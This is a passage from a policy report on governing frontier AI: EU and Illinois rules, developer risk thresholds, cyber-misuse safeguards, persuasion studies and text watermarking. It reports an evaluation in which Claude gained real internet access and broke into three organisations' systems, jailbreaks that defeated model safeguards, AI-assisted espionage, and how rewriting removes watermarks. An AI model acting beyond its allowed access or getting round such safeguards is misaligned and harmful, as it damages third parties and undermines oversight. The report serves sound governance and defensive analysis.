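The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators and found none who were qualified, but it must then take the added uncertainty into account. After release, the signatory must normally give some independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It generally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

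Outside testing can create dangers. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a configuration error at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, gave Anthropic's model Claude real internet access during cyber evaluations. Claude then entered the systems of three organisations without permission.

Audits are the main new element of Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have access to all the material it needs, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of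 receiving the auditor's report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

California's frontier law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model, but it does not require an audit. In July 2026, DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement. A draft federal bill would create a licensing system for auditors, and Virginia has told state officials to study a similar idea.

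Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* presents the audits as a move from asking companies to describe their risk management to making them show that it works. This would be an improvement, because publishing a framework doesn't prove that anyone followed it. However, Morrison Foerster says the audits cover compliance with the Act's framework requirements. If auditors read that narrowly, they'll check whether a developer respected its own thresholds without asking whether those thresholds were sensible. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini points out, so a victim cannot sue under it over a missed audit.

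### How developers set their thresholds

The large American developers mostly define thresholds by what a model would enable someone to do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during its development.

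In cyber security, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. This threshold can leave out easier attacks that still do serious damage. The small water utility in the example is not well protected, so a model below that level might help a novice stop its pumps. The Anthropic incidents show that this is plausible, because Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, as Hardwareluxx notes, and not through newly discovered flaws.

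Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a "critical capability level". Release therefore depends on an argument about the finished system as well as on a score.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if a model required safeguards that the company did not have. Under Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, that promise no longer applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

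A serious argument for this change is that if the more careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the public may be no safer. But the promise is now weakest under competitive pressure, when it was most valuable. OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must say so publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. If several developers adopt conditions like these, each can point to another as its reason for continuing.

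The Code has no exception for competition. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, and signatories may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic's policy cannot release the company from that commitment. Anthropic could argue that its model adds little danger because rivals already offer something similar, and the dispute would then be about its acceptance criteria.

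### Whether developers can set their own pass mark

The main objection to this process is that a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, tests its own model and announces that it has passed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and other groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

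The Code requires providers to evaluate models and estimate risks with methods that are at least state of the art. Samwald and colleagues define state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers already accept as best practice. A provider therefore can't defend an outdated test by showing that all its competitors use it too.

This reply works better for measurement than for choosing the pass mark. Two developers could run the same excellent trial, find that their models help one novice in twenty to stop the pumps, and still disagree about whether to release them. Each would have to justify its choice, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk for deciding which was right.

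The stronger reply is that the developer's decision does not bind the regulator. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, the Commission could run the water test, decide that one novice in twenty is too many and require stronger safeguards.

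It has not yet publicly rejected a developer's acceptance criteria. Until it does, developers have good reason to improve their tests but little guidance on how strict their criteria must be.

### The AI Office since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A panel of 60 independent experts and a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, support enforcement, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

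The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Recipients risk a fine if they give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If their answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model.

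The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's incidents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, which would make it less dependent on developers' results (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

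In October the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices since. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This seriously weakens a system that relies on self-reporting, because developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed.

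The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or any fine over the incidents.

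Any case would raise the difficult question of whether the Act covers the escapes. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers think this exemption applies to the escapes. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also show that risk assessment failed during internal research.

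Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But a court would have to reconcile that duty with the research exemption. If the court read the exemption broadly, the Commission might be unable to act on poor testing during development until the model reached the market.

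## Building in safeguards against use for cyber attacks

Cyber offence is easier to measure than the other risks on the Code of Practice's list because testers can build an isolated network, let a model attack it and record how far it gets.

### What current models can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

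AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could be chance, but no earlier model had completed it at all.

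Both simulations are easier than an attack on a well-run network. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself. A small water utility with an exposed remote-access system would still be at risk.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The estimate is uncertain for the longest tasks, because AISI has only six that take eight hours or more. A developer forecasting when its models will cross a danger threshold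 should still plan for months rather than years.

In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help; or
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

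OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most informative test. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core, along with ordinary research tools. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the finished product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control within 12 hours.

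Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, is weaker evidence because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore ran a second test with 20 more recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Irregular, the outside testing firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's results, perhaps because the two teams use "hardened" differently. OpenAI's rating also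 involves some judgement, since its definition requires attacks on "many" hardened systems and its experts describe attacks on two.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Simulations can't show whether real attackers find a model useful. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to break into companies and government agencies. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful.

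People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack, which the human operator then reviewed in two to ten minutes. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so its main advantage was speed and scale. Claude made mistakes that slowed the group down, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

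According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, security specialists doubted the 80–90% figure. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic named no victims and published no logs. The problem extends beyond this case, since much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for AI use in real attacks also comes from AI companies. But even if Claude did only half the work, attackers carried out successful break-ins using a product that was on general sale and trained to refuse such requests.

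### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The first safeguard is to filter the training data before training begins. The developer screens documents by keyword, or with a small model that detects dangerous content, and leaves out any documents that these methods flag.

The best results for filtering training data come from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, filtered out texts related to biological weapons and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used in training. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material when trained on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of it.

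In cyber security, filtering would make the model much less useful for legitimate work. A developer could instead make narrower models for particular jobs. A hospital's scheduling assistant, for example, doesn't need to analyse browser code. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that the developer would then have to build and maintain many models, and it's unclear how reliably the excluded abilities would stay absent.

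Filtering fails when the user supplies what the developer left out, either in the prompt or by letting the model search the web. A developer can discover this before release by testing the model as an attacker would use it, with search tools and reference material.

### Training the model to refuse

After the main training, the developer shows the model examples of good refusals and rewards it for responding safely. For Astra, OpenAI also built practice environments based on real cyber-related use, in which the model had to act safely throughout a task. OpenAI then trained the model against prompts designed to trick it.

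In OpenAI's tests with jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This comparison may overstate Astra's advantage because, according to the system card, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests uses prompts created to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts come from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training.

A refusal rate of 91.5% also offers less protection than it appears to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower. OpenAI's other jailbreak test is more realistic in this respect, because it counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

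Safeguards also make the model refuse some harmless requests. In biology, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous test requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needlessly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. In cyber security, OpenAI limits needless refusals by using two settings. Under the stricter one, which applies to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

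When refusal training fails, the model helps with the cyber attack, and nothing in its answer alerts the developer. The developer therefore needs another safeguard that does not depend on the model's judgement.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories. OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier checks every conversation for discussion of cyber security and biological or chemical weapons. If it finds any, a slower model checks whether the answer falls into a forbidden category and, if so, blocks it. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the numerical activity inside the main model and can pause an answer partway through while the slower model checks it.

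These safeguards take computing power and add delays. Each model also needs its own classifiers to monitor its internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. OpenAI runs a related system that monitors Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions by the model itself, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges the system's "significant compute cost".

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several exchanges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

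Astra did better. Four private firms tested it with more information than ordinary users get, including which safeguard had blocked them, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attacks, and the company added countermeasures. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip.

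OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests, will probably exist for any model of this kind. The realistic aim is to make them slow and difficult to find. A state-sponsored group can easily spare six hours of expert work. Requiring that much work would keep out most novices, but only until someone published the jailbreak.

Customers complain the same day if a classifier blocks their legitimate work, but the developer may not discover a missed attack for months, if ever. A developer that adjusts the classifier mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it too lenient.

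### Why rare attacks cause so many false alarms

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless requests if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. If its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

Suppose a classifier screens 10 million requests, 100 of which are attacks. If it catches 95 of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests, it will flag about 10,000 legitimate requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be malicious, so if a provider banned everyone the classifier flagged, almost all of those banned would be legitimate users.

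A second review can fix much of this. Suppose a slower model examines only the flagged requests, confirms 90% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the legitimate ones. The provider then blocks about 86 attacks and 100 legitimate requests, so nearly half of the blocked requests are malicious. Compared with a single review, this lets through nine more attacks but wrongly refuses 9,900 fewer legitimate requests. The slower model reads only about one request in a thousand, which keeps the cost down.

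The provider could catch some of those attacks by making the first classifier more sensitive. The last row shows the results if that classifier caught 99% of attacks but wrongly flagged 1% of everything else.

| Invented example, per day | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | about 10,000 |
| Classifier, then second review | about 86 | about 100 |
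| More suspicious classifier, then second review | about 89 | about 1,000 |

The last arrangement stops three or four more attacks but blocks 900 more legitimate requests. That would be worthwhile if one of those attacks could shut down a hospital, but not if most of them came from students trying out a password cracker.

People could not do the second review at this scale. At five minutes each, 10,095 flagged requests would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 eight-hour shifts. A provider needs to automate most of these reviews and can keep its human reviewers for the few requests that could lead to serious harm.

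The example overstates how well the second review would work. The legitimate requests that the first classifier flags are unusually hard to judge, because many come from security professionals whose work looks like an attack. A second model that sees only the same text will clear far fewer than 99% of them. It needs different information, such as the account's history or the user's identity.

### Watching accounts over time

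The espionage campaign shows why a provider has to examine activity across requests. Many of the tasks looked legitimate by themselves, but the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims.

OpenAI similarly refers accounts that reach certain risk thresholds for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. It can then watch the account more closely, switch it to the stricter refusal setting, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the account. A company that builds its own product on OpenAI's model, such as a hospital software firm, can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the company and all its customers.

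This kind of monitoring requires the provider to keep and examine records of what users do, which some customers will not accept. OpenAI promises certain customers that it will retain none of their data, which limits what an investigator can reconstruct later. Each provider can also monitor only its own service. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, and an attacker who divides the work among several providers may look harmless to all of them.

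Account monitoring usually detects an attack only after it has begun. The group had already broken into a handful of organisations when Anthropic caught it. Monitoring is therefore better at limiting a campaign than at preventing the first intrusion, and a provider shouldn't rely on it to stop an attack that would do all its damage in an hour.

### Checking the identity of defenders

The last safeguard gives fuller access to people who verify their identity. Organisations and individuals can apply to OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Its tier for defensive work is called Daybreak Blue, and individual members must turn on stronger account protection.

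OpenAI tested how much defensive work Astra would complete with and without this access. The access raised completion from 2.4% to 92% on requests to build a working demonstration of a flaw, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks for security testing. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. It fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, many of which fall outside the programme's purpose.

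These figures measure usefulness to defenders, not how well the programme keeps attackers out. A thief could take over a verified account, or a verified employee could attack someone else's network. An identity check cannot prevent the second case because it establishes who the user is, not which systems that person has permission to test. OpenAI therefore still monitors verified users and blocks the most dangerous requests. If the programme fails, the first sign may be an unfamiliar target or pattern of work on a trusted account.

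Verification also takes time and favours organisations that already have security staff. A bank can assign someone to complete the application, but a rural water company whose only computer specialist works part-time may not know the programme exists.

### Blanket refusal, tiered access or delay

NIS2 requires the operators it covers to manage vulnerabilities in their own networks, and a frontier model could help them do so. But the model provider's duty to prevent misuse gives the provider a reason to refuse. The conflict is sharpest when an operator wants a proof-of-concept exploit. A scan may find hundreds of vulnerabilities in a power company's systems, and the company can't shut down equipment to fix them all. It could use working exploits to find out which vulnerabilities an attacker could really use, but an attacker could use the same exploits.

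**Blanket refusal** is the simplest policy, but it hinders defenders. Astra's standard setting comes close to this for demonstrations, completing 2.4% of requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also stop long-running tasks unrelated to security.

The benefit of refusal depends on whether attackers have an alternative. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model performed just as well with more guidance from its user. A skilled group turned away by one provider can do that extra work or go elsewhere. Refusal is more effective against unskilled attackers, who need the most help and are the least able to replace it.

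**Delayed release** gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. By 13 May, Schneier had noted that GPT-5.5 was comparable and generally available. The limited release therefore gave defenders about five weeks at most before the public had a similar model. GPT-5.5 did have safeguards, but AISI's experts had defeated them in six hours.

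OpenAI's delay was similar. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, and spent part of the time in between strengthening refusals and monitoring.

A month is long enough for a browser maker, which can send fixes to its users automatically, but rarely for a utility that must wait for a planned shutdown to update a pump controller. A delay therefore gives the least protection to the operators whose failure would cause the most harm, unless they or their equipment suppliers are among the first to get access.

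**Tiered access** is the only one of these policies that gives defenders an advantage while it lasts, and it has become common. Anthropic and Google also put their most capable cyber configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The Daybreak Blue results suggest that a provider can restore most of the help defenders need without permitting everything. The weakness of tiered access is that the provider must choose whom to admit. If large technology companies are admitted first, small utilities will face attackers with better tools before they get those tools themselves.

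On present evidence, the best arrangement is tiered access, with a short delay between tiers so that the first can start repairs. The provider should invite infrastructure operators and their suppliers instead of waiting for them to apply. Blanket refusal still makes sense for a narrow class of requests that no defender needs to make, such as a request to attack a live system without its owner's permission.

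### What survives the release of the weights

Most of these safeguards run on the provider's servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies of the model. A company that builds a product on a downloaded copy can add its own filters, but an attacker using one will not add them.

Refusal training is stored in a model's weights and is copied with them, but fine-tuning can quickly undo it. Developers have also tried to make trained models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a small amount of further training may restore that knowledge, and that the model may infer it again from related facts.

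Filtering the training data is the most durable safeguard, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered language models resisted such further training, but could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective in models that work with proteins rather than text, but not necessarily durable against further training. The protection from filtering thus seems to depend on the kind of model and the attacker's effort.

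Both studies concern biology. Their results may not carry over to cyber security, where the dangerous skill is so close to ordinary programming.

Meanwhile, open-weight models are catching up. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, models with roughly Astra's abilities will be available to download between January and April 2027. This is a rough projection from two models, and Astra may have been an unusually large advance, but it still gives infrastructure operators a sensible deadline for fixing their most exposed systems.

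A developer considering an open release should therefore modify the model as an attacker could, by training away its refusals and adding tools and reference material, and then run the threshold tests. If the modified model crosses the threshold, no safeguard in the weights can be relied on to bring the risk back down. The developer should then keep the model on its own servers, where it can repair a faulty classifier within hours, because it cannot recall copies once they are downloaded.

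Keeping the weights closed has a drawback for defenders too. A water company may be unwilling to send diagrams of its control network to an outside provider, and running the model on its own computers would avoid this. The developer could license a copy to the company under contract, but would then depend on the company to protect the weights from theft.

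## Reducing use for disinformation and manipulation

A comment complaining about electricity prices is lawful and harmless, even if a model wrote it. It becomes part of a deception when one office posts 500 versions under the names of 500 invented pensioners. The harm comes from the false identities, the scale and the coordination, which may not be visible in any one output. A filter that checks outputs one at a time can therefore detect much less than it can in cyber security, where working attack code is dangerous by itself.

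Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Manipulation is broader and can use true statements, for example when a speaker hides their identity and motives. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions.

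### How well models persuade

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared frontier models with several groups of people. Its four experiments included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

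| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The conditions favoured the debaters. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

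The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also could not tell when they were being misled, since their sense that their partner had lied barely correlated (0.05) with the share of false claims.

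In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect and any effect on donations were no longer detectable.

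*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier experiments with 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Developers can intervene in both, and both mattered more than a model's size or its use of personal details. Where they increased persuasion, they also reduced accuracy. A developer that rewards a model for changing minds but not for accuracy should therefore expect the model to become less truthful. A threshold based on computing power alone could miss a smaller model trained to persuade.

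### How far real operations reach

Developers' threat reports describe much weaker effects. OpenAI's first report covered operations based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and found that none had gained significant traction or reached large audiences, according to Michigan Public (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that AI-generated content did not appear to determine how much engagement posts received, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them mattered more.

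The experiments and the reports measure different things. The researchers paid participants for their attention, whereas an influence operator has to attract it first. Human canvassers would need about 23,000 working hours to hold 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each. An AI could hold them all at once, but the operator would still have to find 100,000 people willing to talk for that long.

The threat reports may also understate the danger. OpenAI can describe only the operations it has caught, and the most successful ones may be the best hidden. Campaigns that rely on posts and comments also reveal little about what a model could achieve in long private conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some covert operations reportedly now hold such conversations. For now, a developer will probably do more good by making it harder to build a fake audience than by trying to make its model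 less persuasive.

### Rules on impersonation and political targeting

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid political campaigning, election interference, and using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic used to ban all campaign content, but since September 2025 it has allowed ordinary political writing while forbidding deception and the targeting of voters.

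Anthropic's approach interferes less with legitimate politics but is harder to enforce. If a user asks for ten versions of a leaflet, the model cannot tell whether the user is a candidate's volunteer or a foreign agent. Other requests reveal more, such as those from the accounts in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), which used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. A developer could require its model to refuse to write posts for real forums in the voices of several invented members of the public. It could then test that the model refuses these requests but still writes dialogue for a novel or a training exercise for moderators.

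Based on Hackenburg and colleagues' results, slowing a chatbot down during political discussions would remove its advantage over expert debaters. But the chatbot would still match those debaters and could talk to thousands of people at once. Slowing it down would also give honest users worse answers, which would burden them more than an accuracy requirement would.

An influence operation can continue after a model refuses to help with it. ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But operators may use different models at different stages, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, so another provider's model might accept the request.

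### Connecting accounts that work together

A single ChatGPT account generated a batch of comments that six X accounts then posted, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). OpenAI could see one customer writing several opinions and X could see six accounts posting them, so someone had to match the texts to link the ChatGPT account to the X accounts.

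The account monitoring that providers use against cyber attacks therefore works better against disinformation and manipulation if they can compare their records with platforms' data. A provider could keep searchable fingerprints of text from accounts it already suspects and let platforms check posts against them. Platforms can contribute information that the provider lacks, such as login patterns and the timing of posts. This exchange would reduce privacy, because both companies would hold and compare records of political speech. Limiting it to accounts with other signs of deception protects more users' privacy but will miss careful operators.

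### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a pattern in the output that software can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method published by Google DeepMind. A simplified version has three steps:

1. A secret key, combined with the previous few words, gives each possible next word a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin.
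2. The model draws two candidates for the next word using its normal probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it chooses at random.
3. Later, a detector with the same key recalculates the scores of all the words in the text and counts the 1s.

In text without the watermark, about half the words score 1. Suppose the model's two draws are different words 40% of the time. When they differ, the chosen word has a 75% chance of scoring 1, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When they are the same, the chance stays at 50%. Overall, 60% of the words in watermarked text score 1 (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%).

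A watermarked text of 200 words would therefore contain about 120 words that score 1, instead of the 100 expected by chance. Unmarked text would reach 120 only about 0.3% of the time. The expected count for a watermarked text of *n* words is 0.2√*n* standard deviations above chance, which is 1.4 for 50 words, 2.8 for 200 and 6.3 for 1,000. The real method strengthens the signal by running many rounds of this contest for each word, but it still needs enough text.

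Editing weakens the watermark because replacement words score 1 only half the time. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the expected count falls to 110, which unmarked text would reach about 9% of the time. Detection would then need four times as much text to reach the same confidence. In practice, editing weakens the watermark further because each score depends on the preceding words, so changing one word also scrambles the scores of the next few. A complete rewrite removes the watermark, and an operator can use an open-weight model to do this.

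Factual text is also harder to watermark. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia* in which only "Mathematica" can come next. Both draws are then the same, so the score does not help detect the watermark.

Short texts are the biggest problem for detecting influence operations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters of the EU's marking code set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, below which watermarking can harm quality. Most social media comments are shorter than that. But if a model wrote a batch of comments in one long answer, as in the X case, investigators could in principle test them together as one text.

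A detected watermark shows that a model helped to produce a text, possibly by translating it, but not that the text is false or that anyone misused the model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may lose the watermark if a customer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words. Anthropic has so far limited its text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. This helps security because anyone with the detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared.

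### Signed provenance data

Developers can attach a signed record to a file showing where its content came from. C2PA, an open standard, puts this record in the file's metadata, which is stored alongside the image or sound. The cryptographic signature lets software check who issued the record and whether the file has changed since. Camera makers use the same standard, so a news agency could use it to show that a photograph is genuine.

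Anyone can remove C2PA metadata by taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format. OpenAI therefore combines C2PA with SynthID watermarks for images and audio. Watermarks may survive more changes, but OpenAI notes that they generally provide less context than metadata. These measures don't cover tools whose makers haven't adopted them, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out. The lack of a mark is therefore not evidence that an image is real.

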